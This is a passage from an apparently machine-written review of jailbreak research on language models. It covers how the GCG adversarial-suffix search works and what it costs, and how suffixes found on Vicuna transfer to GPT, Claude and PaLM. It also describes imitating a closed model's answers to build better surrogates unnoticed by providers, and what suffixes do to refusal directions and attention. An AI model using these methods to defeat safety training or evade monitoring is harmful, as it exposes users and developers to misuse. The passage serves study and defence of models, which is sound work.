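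A model that has begun to agree usually goes on to answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models with their base models and found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model, began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. Forcing it to start with an apology and "but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers to 2%. Conversely, starting a safety-trained model's reply with a few tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate from almost zero to more than 50%.

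Ordinary training methods make this likely. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to comply and then refuses. RLHF scores the model's own answers, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training rarely reaches the text that would follow a different opening. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, and their model then resisted several common attacks better.

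*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, though it relies on Qi and colleagues' paper for this. Struppek and colleagues provide more recent evidence, having successfully attacked 50 open models by writing the start of the reply themselves. GCG is for attackers who can write only the user's message and so have to get the model to produce the opening.

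### The search

The search begins with 20 arbitrary tokens after the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to replace one of them. The program runs the model forward and backward once to estimate the loss for each replacement, then shortlists the 256 most promising at every position, 5,120 in total. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to find the actual loss, and keeps the best. Then it calculates new gradients and repeats the process, 500 times in the original experiments.

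In each step, the program tests one in 1,250 of the possible replacements. If it picked 512 at random from all 640,000, only about four would come from the shortlist. The shortlist doesn't have to be very accurate, because the exact test rejects bad candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this: it predicts the gradient instead of calculating it, but still chooses the replacement by its true loss.

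An attacker without the weights can't make the shortlist, because a backward run needs every weight in the model and a hosted service returns only text or, at best, some probabilities. Ranking the replacements by trial and error would take 640,000 queries for each step, and every reply would have to include the probability of the chosen opening. By the usual rule of thumb, which *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) also uses, a backward run takes about as much compute as two forward runs. Someone with the weights can therefore get a rough version of the same ranking with the compute of about three forward runs instead of 640,000. An attacker without the weights who can see enough probabilities could test random replacements instead, but only about one in 125 would be on the shortlist.

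A suffix found for one request may not work for another. To find one that works for many, GCG adds up the losses and gradients for several requests and looks for replacements that lower the total. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests. They got better results by starting with one and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They also scaled the gradients to the same length before adding them, so that no single request dominated the shortlist.

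Gradients can be added across models in the same way if the models divide text into the same tokens, because each position in the gradient then refers to the same token in every model. The 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna both use LLaMA's vocabulary, so Zou and colleagues could search on both at once. They hoped that a suffix that worked on several models would also work on models whose weights they did not have, and some of their suffixes did work on ChatGPT.

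### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on a new benchmark of their own, AdvBench, which consists of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings. For the strings, the model had to produce an exact text of 16 tokens on average. For the requests, any real attempt to comply counted. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt and two methods, GBDA and PEZ, that search among blends of tokens and then convert the result into real ones. All the methods had 20 tokens and 500 steps. The figures are success rates in percent:

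| Method | Vicuna-7B: exact string | Vicuna-7B: one suffix per request | Vicuna-7B: one suffix, 100 new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat: exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat: one suffix per request | Llama-2-7B-Chat: one suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 | 57 | 56 | 84 |

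The columns for new requests show how one suffix per method, prepared on 25 requests, performed on 100 others. GCG's suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84 of them, so it was effective beyond the requests used in the search. But the 84% comes from a single suffix, and another run might have found a better or worse one. It is also strange that suffixes made for individual requests did worse on Llama 2, at 56%, than one shared suffix. The paper describes the 56% as "a vast majority" and doesn't explain why it is lower.

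Testing all positions made a large difference for the exact strings, where GCG and AutoPrompt used the same number of tests per step. However, the comparison leaves out ARCA, the stronger of the two attacks in Carlini and colleagues' experiments a month earlier.

The results for exact strings can be scored by checking whether the model produced the text. For harmful requests, an attack succeeds if the model makes a "reasonable attempt" to comply, even an incompetent one, and deciding this sometimes takes human judgement. Later teams automated the decision with methods that can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues made their own GCG suffix and scored the replies in two ways, by searching for typical refusal phrases and by asking another model whether the reply was harmful. For Vicuna-7B the success rates were similar, at 73% by phrase search and 77% by the other model's judgement.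 For Marcoroni, a model they had not used in the search for the suffix, the rates were 95% and 50%. In one case Marcoroni treated some words in the suffix as part of the task and wrote a harmless programming exercise, which the phrase search counted as a success because it contained no refusal.

### Was Vicuna an easy test?

Vicuna had probably learned to refuse only by imitating ChatGPT, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned to prevent toxic output. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method not designed as an attack, did as well as GCG on Vicuna when a single suffix had to work on new requests. Vicuna's refusals were evidently easy to overcome when the attacker tried to make it begin its answer by agreeing. The attacks that failed in Carlini and colleagues' tests had a harder goal, which was to make the model say a specific toxic phrase.

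Other teams' suffixes succeeded less often, even on Vicuna. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) searched for suffixes that succeeded on 79% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 96% with Guanaco-7B, a similar model. Zhang and colleagues' 73% to 77% is close to the 79% for Vicuna-7B, so the original 98% seems unusually high.

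Llama-2-7B-Chat was a much better test. It had the lowest average attack success rate in *HarmBench* (2024), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. GCG was the most effective attack on robust models like this one, but it succeeded only 31.8% of the time, far less than in the original paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because HarmBench used different requests and judged the answers automatically. Even so, 31.8% is a high success rate against the most robust model in the comparison, and it shows that the attack didn't depend on Vicuna's weak training.

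A model's training affected its robustness far more than its size did. The HarmBench team found no connection between size and robustness within model families, across sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights, but robustness varied widely between families. They also trained a 7B model directly against GCG, updating the suffixes as the model learned to resist them. This cut GCG's success rate to 5.9%, but helped less against attacks that worked differently from GCG. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without this training.

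More safety training doesn't always help against gradient-based attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary one and one with extra safety training using reinforcement learning. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests with the ordinary version and 67% with the other. They think this is because the extra training used attacks written in normal language, which look nothing like the strings GCG finds. Their searches ran for only ten steps, so the figures show how quickly each model can be broken, not how well it would resist a full search.

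### What the search costs

Jain and colleagues estimated that the original attack on two models takes 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 512 tests and one gradient calculation per model in each of the 500 steps. They also estimated that GCG needs between 100,000 and a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, where a few gradient calculations can be enough. They saw this as helpful to defenders, because a defence that multiplies an already large amount of computation may make the attack impractical.

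These searches cost little money, however. The HarmBench team needed 20 minutes on one A100 processor to make a suffix for one request on a 7B model. Zhang and colleagues needed about 12 hours on two A100s for a search over 25 requests and four models. At shawwn's estimate of $2 an hour per A100, the first search costs less than a dollar and the second about $50. The suffix from the second search can be reused for other requests at no further cost.

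Larger models take more computation to attack, because every test is a run of the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation GCG needed to succeed on half of 200 requests. It needed 20 times as much for the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as for the 0.5B version, although the larger model is only about 15 times the size. The success rate after ten steps fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one. HarmBench's finding that size makes no difference came from larger models and probably much longer searches, so a bigger model may delay this attack without stopping it.

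Attacks that need less computation often work better. In the same experiments, a set of ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 94% of requests with the 7B model, and reached a 50% success rate with less than 6% of the computation that GCG needed. Someone who only wants a harmful answer from their own copy of a model therefore has little reason to use GCG, and could instead fine-tune the refusals away, as Jain and colleagues note. Gradient search is more useful to researchers who want to measure how a model behaves in the worst case, and to attackers whose target is a model they can't download.

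### Later search methods

Researchers have since changed almost every part of GCG, and *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists several variants. I-GCG changes the target openings, the starting strings and how the suffix is updated. DSN lowers the probability of a refusal as well as raising that of an agreement. AmpleGCG trains a model on successful suffixes to write new ones without a fresh search each time. The paper's own method keeps GCG's basic step but runs several short searches and continues the promising ones, because a single long search can get stuck.

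*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) studies what happens when the added tokens are placed somewhere other than the end of the prompt, such as before the request. This matters for safety tests because a model that resists suffixes may still be vulnerable to the same kind of string in another position.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with access to more than 30 published methods devised search algorithms that outperformed all of them. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas.

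## Testing closed models with attacks made on Vicuna and StableVicuna

In the summer of 2023, two research groups used small open chatbots to prepare attacks on closed models. In June, Wang, Chen and colleagues altered words in short texts until Alpaca, Vicuna or StableVicuna misread them, then gave the same texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*DecodingTrust*). In July, Zou and colleagues tested five closed models with suffixes they had found on Vicuna using GCG. Both groups tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

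Wang's group counted an attack as successful when the model gave a wrong answer to a harmless question, such as whether a film review is favourable, while Zou's group counted one as successful when the model tried to carry out a harmful request. A model that is vulnerable to one kind of attack may not be vulnerable to the other, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared.

### Making GPT-4 misread a text

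*DecodingTrust* covers eight aspects of the GPT models, including toxicity, bias and privacy. It won an outstanding-paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, as Microsoft Research's *DecodingTrust* page records. The part on altered texts uses five tasks from GLUE, an older set of language tests:

- SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- QQP: do two questions mean the same thing?
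- QNLI: does a sentence answer a given question?
- RTE: does one statement follow from another?
- MNLI: does one statement follow from another, contradict it, or neither?

MNLI has two test sets, so each average below combines six scores.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used 14 attack methods to build AdvGLUE, a set of 4,978 texts, mostly by altering GLUE examples until BERT and RoBERTa, two language models older than ChatGPT, got them wrong. GPT-4 answered 78.18% of AdvGLUE correctly and GPT-3.5 67.37%, while the best model on its public leaderboard scored 65.77%. Changing a single word could still fool GPT-4, which switched to the wrong answer about one review when "experienced" became "skilled". Warning GPT-4 in advance about typos and other deliberate changes only raised its accuracy to 78.41%.

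Wang, Chen and colleagues then made new texts against chatbots instead of BERT. Their surrogates were Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, and they used five methods that are supposed to change the words but keep the meaning:

- TextBugger misspells important words.
- TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, which it finds by comparing numerical representations of word meanings.
- BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context.
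- SememePSO takes replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and searches for the best combination.
- SemAttack uses the surrogate's gradients to choose a combination of replacements.

All five need a way to tell whether a change helps. The researchers had the surrogate calculate the probability of each permitted answer, such as "yes" and "no", and the attack looked for changes that moved probability from the right answer to a wrong one. This produced about 42,000 texts, which they called AdvGLUE++. The table shows the average accuracy of the GPT models in percent, and how many points they lost compared with unaltered texts:

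| Texts | GPT-4 | Points lost | GPT-3.5 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.61 | – | 79.14 | – |
| AdvGLUE | 78.18 | 9.4 | 67.37 | 11.8 |
| AdvGLUE++, made on Alpaca | 55.64 | 32.0 | 49.23 | 29.9 |
| AdvGLUE++, made on Vicuna | 58.99 | 28.6 | 50.42 | 28.7 |
| AdvGLUE++, made on StableVicuna | 63.34 | 24.3 | 59.73 | 19.4 |

On the texts made on Alpaca, for example, GPT-4 lost 87.61 − 55.64 = 31.97 points. (For AdvGLUE the paper prints a loss of 8.97 points, but 87.61 − 78.18 is 9.43. The printed figure is probably a copying error, since it is the correct loss for a different wording of the prompt.) GPT-4 gave an answer outside the permitted options less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the lost points come from wrong answers.

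To calculate the losses, the paper subtracts every score from the same accuracy on unaltered texts. But each collection contains more versions of some originals than of others, depending on how easily attacks on them fooled the surrogate. StableVicuna's 7,734 texts for QNLI, for instance, all come from the same 1,000 examples. If GPT-4 was also less accurate on the unaltered originals that have more versions, the losses in the table are too large.

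### Which surrogate worked best

Texts made by attacking Alpaca, the weakest of the three chatbots, were the hardest for both GPT models, and Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that these attacks transfer best. However, Alpaca's lead over Vicuna comes from one task, QQP, where GPT-4 was right on only 23.14% of Alpaca's texts and GPT-3.5 on 24.62%. Without QQP, Vicuna is the better surrogate, since GPT-4's average accuracy is 57.0% on Vicuna's texts and 62.1% on Alpaca's, and GPT-3.5's is 46.4% and 54.1%.

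StableVicuna, the only one of the three trained with RLHF, comes last either way. The paper doesn't explain why. StableVicuna may have been easy to fool, since its collection is the largest, with 18,409 texts against 11,484 for Alpaca. A change just big enough to fool a weak surrogate may not fool GPT-4.

Gradients gave no clear advantage. SemAttack, the only method that needs them, did best when the surrogate was Alpaca (56% average success against the two GPT models) or StableVicuna (44%). With Vicuna as the surrogate, TextFooler succeeded 61% of the time and SemAttack 41%. TextFooler needs answer probabilities and many queries, which a downloaded model provides, but it doesn't need the gradients that GCG depends on.

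These success rates count every wrong answer to an altered text, including answers that GPT-4 would have got wrong anyway. For film reviews altered with the help of Vicuna, the average success rate against GPT-4 was 15.4%, but GPT-4 also misjudged 12.6% of the unaltered reviews. The paper also reports a 100% success rate for BERT-ATTACK against GPT-3.5 on one part of MNLI, with Vicuna as the surrogate. Vicuna's whole collection for that part has 502 texts. Several other methods have success rates there such as 76.92% and 81.82%, which match 10 out of 13 and 9 out of 11, so the 100% probably comes from a handful of texts too.

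### Did the altered texts keep their right answers?

As with HotFlip's film reviews, an answer that differs from the original label is a mistake only if the change preserved the meaning. This is a particular problem for QQP, because when a program replaces a word in one of two matching questions, they may no longer mean the same thing. A model that correctly calls them different is then marked wrong.

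For AdvGLUE, five annotators checked each machine-altered text that had passed the automatic filters, and the researchers kept it only if at least four gave the original answer. The filters and annotators together rejected about 90% of the texts. In the abstract, Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to changed or unclear meaning, but they give a different breakdown later in the paper. The filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts, either because the texts did not fool all the surrogates or because more than 15% of their words had changed. The annotators then rejected roughly half or more of the rest.

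*DecodingTrust* describes no such check for AdvGLUE++. GPT-4 may therefore have scored lower on the new texts because chatbots are better surrogates than BERT, or because the new texts include many faulty questions of the kind annotators removed from AdvGLUE. Both are probably true, but the study can't show how much each lowered the scores.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine methods. The readers gave the official answer for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered reviews. Their accuracy was 85.9% on reviews altered by TextFooler, 71.1% on those altered by BERT-ATTACK and 63.5% on those altered by PSO, the search method behind SememePSO. People therefore lost about 17 points on altered reviews, while GPT-4 lost 3 to 10 points on the film reviews in AdvGLUE++. The two tests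 used different reviews and a different mix of methods, but GPT-4's losses on this task are no evidence that it reads altered reviews worse than people do.

*AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people gave the official answer for only 71.5% of a sample of TextFooler's QQP texts, mainly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". GPT-4's score of 23.14% on Alpaca's QQP texts therefore looks suspicious. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, and GPT-4 had scored 92.18% on the QQP part of AdvGLUE, which people had checked.

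Faulty questions probably don't explain the whole loss, though. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer to 77% of the QQP texts that TextFooler made on Alpaca, far more than the 28.5% that people got wrong in the *AdvExpander* experiment. Unless the Alpaca texts were much worse than that sample, many of them fooled GPT-4. Having people check the texts would have shown how many.

The test is still in use. The aiXamine testing platform includes *Adversarial GLUE++*, which is based on *DecodingTrust*. In August 2026, Gemini 3 scored 77.15 overall for robustness to adversarial inputs, GPT-5 scored 71.60 and GPT-4o scored 62.59 (*aiXamine*, 2026). Each score is an average of ten results, so the scores can't be compared directly with the 2023 accuracies. If the platform reuses the 2023 texts, any faulty questions among them lower these scores as well.

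### Making closed models comply with harmful requests

Altered meaning isn't a problem for GCG suffixes, because no change to a prompt should make a chatbot produce harmful content. Zou and colleagues made three such suffixes, each on 25 harmful requests. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. For the third, they added the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco, a similar chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. The paper's main table of transfer results gives these success rates in percent:

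| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With "Sure, here's" added | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a suffix made on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With the suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With all three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
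| Any success among the four versions | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

"Claude 1" is Claude Instant 1, one of Anthropic's early models, and PaLM 2 is a Google model.

In the first row, with no attack, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests, about 31 of them, so only the increase above 8% is due to the suffixes. In the second row, the researchers told the model to start its answer with "Sure, here's", which raised compliance slightly for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and not at all for the others.

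The third row is the simplest test of Vicuna as a surrogate. A suffix made only on Vicuna worked on about a third of the requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, 2.6% of those to Claude 1 and none of those to Claude 2. The researchers had two such suffixes and report the better result, so an attacker with only one should expect a somewhat lower success rate.

Adding Guanaco to the search seems to have raised the success rate against Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. It also helped against GPT-3.5 but not against GPT-4. Only one suffix came from a search that included Guanaco, so the improvement may be due to Guanaco or to a lucky run.

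Joining the three suffixes into one long string raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification.

One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each one and leaving the suffix's role in the attack unchanged. GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of them. The group did not repeat this systematically on the other closed models.

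The attacks almost never worked on Claude 2. The 2.1% in the last row amounts to eight requests. Zou and colleagues suggest that a content filter in front of Claude may have blocked some attacks, but they note that Anthropic applied this filter on its chat website and not in the interface for programmers. They set Claude's temperature to 0, which suggests that they used the programmers' interface, and if so, the filter doesn't explain the low rate. They got Claude 2 to answer a harmful request by playing a word game with it before the attack, but this required manual work and they don't report how often it succeeded.

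### The open models they tested

Zou and colleagues also tried the suffixes on open models they had not used in the search, including StableVicuna, Pythia-12B, Falcon-7B, ChatGLM-6B, MPT-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The suffixes worked on close to 100% of the requests for several of them, and noticeably less often on ChatGLM-6B. Some of the models tokenize text differently from Vicuna, so transfer doesn't require a shared vocabulary, although one helps with the search.

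Some of these models were easy to attack. Asking Pythia-12B to begin with "Sure, here's" worked nearly every time, so a high success rate on that model is little evidence that GCG is effective. StableVicuna is a further-trained version of Vicuna-13B, one of the models the researchers used to make the suffixes. A successful attack on it shows that the suffixes still work after some additional training, but not that they work on unrelated models.

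### Why a longer search can transfer less

GCG searches for a suffix with a low loss on the surrogates, without using the closed models. To see how that loss related to success against the closed models, Zou and colleagues tested suffixes taken from different stages of a run that optimized them on Vicuna and Guanaco. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and the suffixes became more successful against the closed models. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate started to fall.

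The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a search adapts to details of the cases it works on that don't hold elsewhere. Early in the run, GCG can probably make progress with tokens that affect many models in a similar way. Some finished suffixes contain near-English fragments that roughly tell the model to repeat the request and begin with "Sure", and another chatbot could respond to those too. Later in the run, the remaining improvements may depend on peculiarities of the four surrogates. GCG accepts a replacement that slightly lowers their loss even if it removes something that had worked on GPT-4.

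The suffixes in the table had the lowest loss after 500 steps, so shorter runs might have given higher transfer rates. An attacker can't tell from the loss when to stop, but could save suffixes during the run and test them on another open model.

### How the success rates were counted

The last row of the table has the highest figures. It counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes, or the string that joins them, worked. This is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, but not of the chance that a particular suffix works. For GPT-4, the best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests, compared with 46.9% when any of the four attempts could count.

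Each additional suffix would probably have added less than the one before. If the versions had succeeded independently of one another, the three with GPT-4 results in the table would together have worked on about 65% of the requests. They actually worked on 46.9%, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same requests. Many of the requests may also resemble one another, since an uncensored version of Vicuna generated the benchmark's harmful requests from the researchers' examples.

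PaLM 2 had more chances to fail than the other models. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer every time, but left PaLM 2 on its more random default settings, because these produced more harmful answers. They took eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. If every reply had the same chance p of being harmful, the rate over eight replies would be

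1 − (1 − p)⁸

A p of 4.7% would give the 31.7% in the Vicuna row. In the last row, PaLM 2 could produce up to 32 replies to a request, so a p of 3.3% would give the reported 66%. The true average success rate per reply was probably higher, because some requests are easier than others, but it could still be far below the figures in the table. The 66% therefore doesn't show that PaLM 2 was easier to attack than GPT-4.

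The rule for judging answers could also have introduced errors. Any "reasonable attempt" to comply counted as a success, and the paper doesn't report how often different judges agreed. A strict judge who counted only usable instructions would presumably have found lower success rates for every model.

The paper gives different numbers for the same results. Its introduction gives success rates of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while a later overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The overview also attributes these rates to suffixes made on the two Vicuna models, but the table shows only about 34% for such a suffix. The table is the better source because it states which suffixes each rate includes. Its highest rates are 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4.

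All of these rates are for the services as they were before publication. Zou and colleagues had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected the published examples to stop working.

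## Why attacks carry over between related models

A suffix that Zou and colleagues found on Vicuna in 2023 also made GPT-3.5 comply with about a third of their harmful requests. Their search method, GCG, used only Vicuna's weights, so the suffix must exploit something the two models have in common. They may have this in common because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Models can also be related through their weights. When a company fine-tunes an open model for its own product, the product starts with the same weights as the attacker's copy.

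### Learning from the target's answers

Zou and colleagues suggested imitation as an explanation because their Vicuna suffixes worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. If they were right, models trained on Claude's answers should be good surrogates for Claude. The group made suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and these had a higher average success rate against a set of closed models than suffixes from other surrogates. But this average doesn't show that the advantage was on Claude, because the Claude-trained models may have been better surrogates for every target.

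Imitation can't be the whole explanation either. The Vicuna suffixes worked about as often on Google's PaLM 2 as on GPT-4, even though Vicuna had not learned from PaLM 2 (but the attack had eight chances to succeed on each PaLM 2 request). In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested suffixes from several surrogates on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those made on Vicuna-13B succeeded on 2% of requests, while those made on LLaMA-3-8B, which is not an imitation of ChatGPT, succeeded on 14%. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 since 2023 and may have trained it to resist Vicuna suffixes, but the result still suggests that a surrogate that has learned from the target isn't always the best one.

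### Measuring how alike two models are

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested the more general idea that similar models share weaknesses. The study used 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between half a billion and 70 billion weights. Each model answered the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times. The prompts were made by disguising each of 313 harmful requests in 33 ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and helpful). The average of the ten scores is the prompt's strength on that model, and the highest score measures its success.

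To compare the models themselves, the researchers used 10,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection. They avoided harmful ones so that the comparison wouldn't just reflect how the models refuse. For each instruction, they recorded a model's activations about four-fifths of the way through its calculation. The activations of two models can't be compared number by number, because one model may have more of them than the other. Instead, the researchers found the 100 instructions whose activations were closest to those of each instruction, and checked whether two models had the same neighbours. If each pairing of an instruction with one of its neighbours is a link, then

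similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one model

Suppose there are only four prompts, and each is linked to its nearest neighbour. Two ask for recipes, one for bread and one for cake. The third asks for the sum of some numbers, and the last asks how much flour a double batch of bread needs. In one model, the two recipes are linked to each other, and so are the two calculations. The other model has the same links except that the flour question is linked to the bread recipe. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

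In the real experiment, every model had a million links. Two models with random neighbours would score about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a score above 0.5, the score for two models that share about two-thirds of their neighbours.

The team then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. They measured the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails on the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The predictions were always good between very similar models. They were also good for some pairs of dissimilar models, but not others, so similarity seems to make transfer likely without being necessary for it. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion weights.

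The paper counts 380 pairs of models, but only 190 are distinct, because it counts each pair in both directions and both measures are the same either way. The six larger models form only 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive versions of Llama 70B. Closely related models have similar training data and methods as well as similar activations, so the correlation can't show which of these makes attacks transfer. The researchers also chose to measure activations at the four-fifths point because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look a little stronger than it is.

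### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately changed how similar a surrogate model was to its target. They fine-tuned the surrogate on the target's answers to Alpaca's 52,000 harmless instructions. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, they also included 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals in the training data. The target never received a harmful request during this process.

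In each of the three pairs tested, one model learned from a model of a different family. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by between 0.10 and 0.12 when Qwen2.5-7B learned from Llama-3.1-8B and when Llama-3.2-3B learned from Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the increase came early in training.

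Transfer improved in all three pairs, on two tests. In the first, the researchers selected the existing jailbreak prompts that were strong on the surrogate and measured how well they worked on the target. Neither the prompts nor the target had changed, so the improvement means the surrogate had become a better guide to which prompts would work. This would help an attacker who can't try thousands of prompts on a monitored service. In the second, they used GCG to make new suffixes on each surrogate before and after the training. The suffixes made afterwards worked better on the target, which is more direct evidence that imitation makes attacks transfer.

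Three pairs is a small sample, and some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. Training the same surrogate on an unrelated model's answers would show how much of the gain comes from copying the target.

Imitation had almost no effect on the similarity between models in the same family, for example when a small Llama model learned from a larger one. Angell and colleagues point out that developers often distil small models from larger ones or train both on the same data, so the models may already be too similar for imitation to add much.

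These results make Zou and colleagues' explanation for Vicuna more plausible. Vicuna's training set of ChatGPT conversations was larger than the sets of answers in these experiments, and it probably also included refusals. Measuring how similar Vicuna became to ChatGPT would require ChatGPT's activations, which only OpenAI has.

An attacker could try to make a surrogate for a newer closed model in the same way. A provider that only looks for harmful requests wouldn't notice, because the questions are harmless. Angell and colleagues didn't test this on a closed model. They argue that stronger refusal training can't stop attackers from exploiting a model's weaknesses by imitating it, so developers should rely more on filters outside the model. Separate filters are sensible anyway, but three experiments on open models are weak evidence that better training wouldn't help.

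### What a suffix does inside the model

Similarity helps to predict transfer, but it doesn't explain how a string of near-nonsense overcomes a refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what suffixes do to a model's activations. They began with what researchers call the refusal direction:

refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

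The further a request's activations lie in this direction, the more the model treats it as harmful. Moving a harmless request's activations the same way can make the model refuse it. A suffix can have the opposite effect, which Ball and colleagues measure as its push:

push = position of the request alone − position of the request with the suffix

Both positions are measured along the refusal direction, so a large push means the suffix makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one to the rest of the model.

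The team used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of four models (Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B), with 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A larger push made success more likely on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. The similarity between the new request and the one for which GCG had found the suffix mattered much less.

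In Vicuna, unlike in the other models, a request's initial position along the refusal direction mattered more than how far the suffix pushed it when the researchers considered all the factors together. Harmful requests are more spread out along that direction in Vicuna than in the other models, and Vicuna answers some of them without any suffix. This is consistent with Vicuna having learned to refuse mainly by imitation.

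Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen far more often than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models can't explain this alone, because it is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues say Llama 3.2 had stronger safety training than Qwen, so a suffix probably has to be stronger to succeed on it. If so, a model that is easy to break can be a poor surrogate, because even a weak suffix works on it.

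The researchers changed GCG's objective to favour a larger push, to test whether this makes attacks succeed more often. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% over 40,000 combinations of requests and suffixes. Giving the push too much weight reduced the rate to below 1%. The push therefore seems to contribute to an attack's success, but aiming for it directly brought only a small gain.

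In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced the suffix's influence through the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. When the researchers stopped information from passing directly from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the attacks failed. Most failed even when the researchers had already started the reply with an agreement, so the suffix does more than make the model begin by agreeing.

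In a successful attack, the suffix rather than the harmful request supplies nearly all the information that reaches the last of these tokens in some layers of the model. Other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, had much less influence. The suffixes with the most influence tended to work on the most requests, with a correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used this to build a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the tokens before the reply. On a set of prompts chosen so that 60% succeeded, it reduced the success rate to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by about two points or less.

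These experiments concern suffixes that work on many requests to one model, not transfer between models, but they suggest why transfer might occur. If refusal is determined at the same few tokens in many chat models, a suffix that takes over those tokens in one model has a fair chance of doing so in another.

### Products built from the same weights

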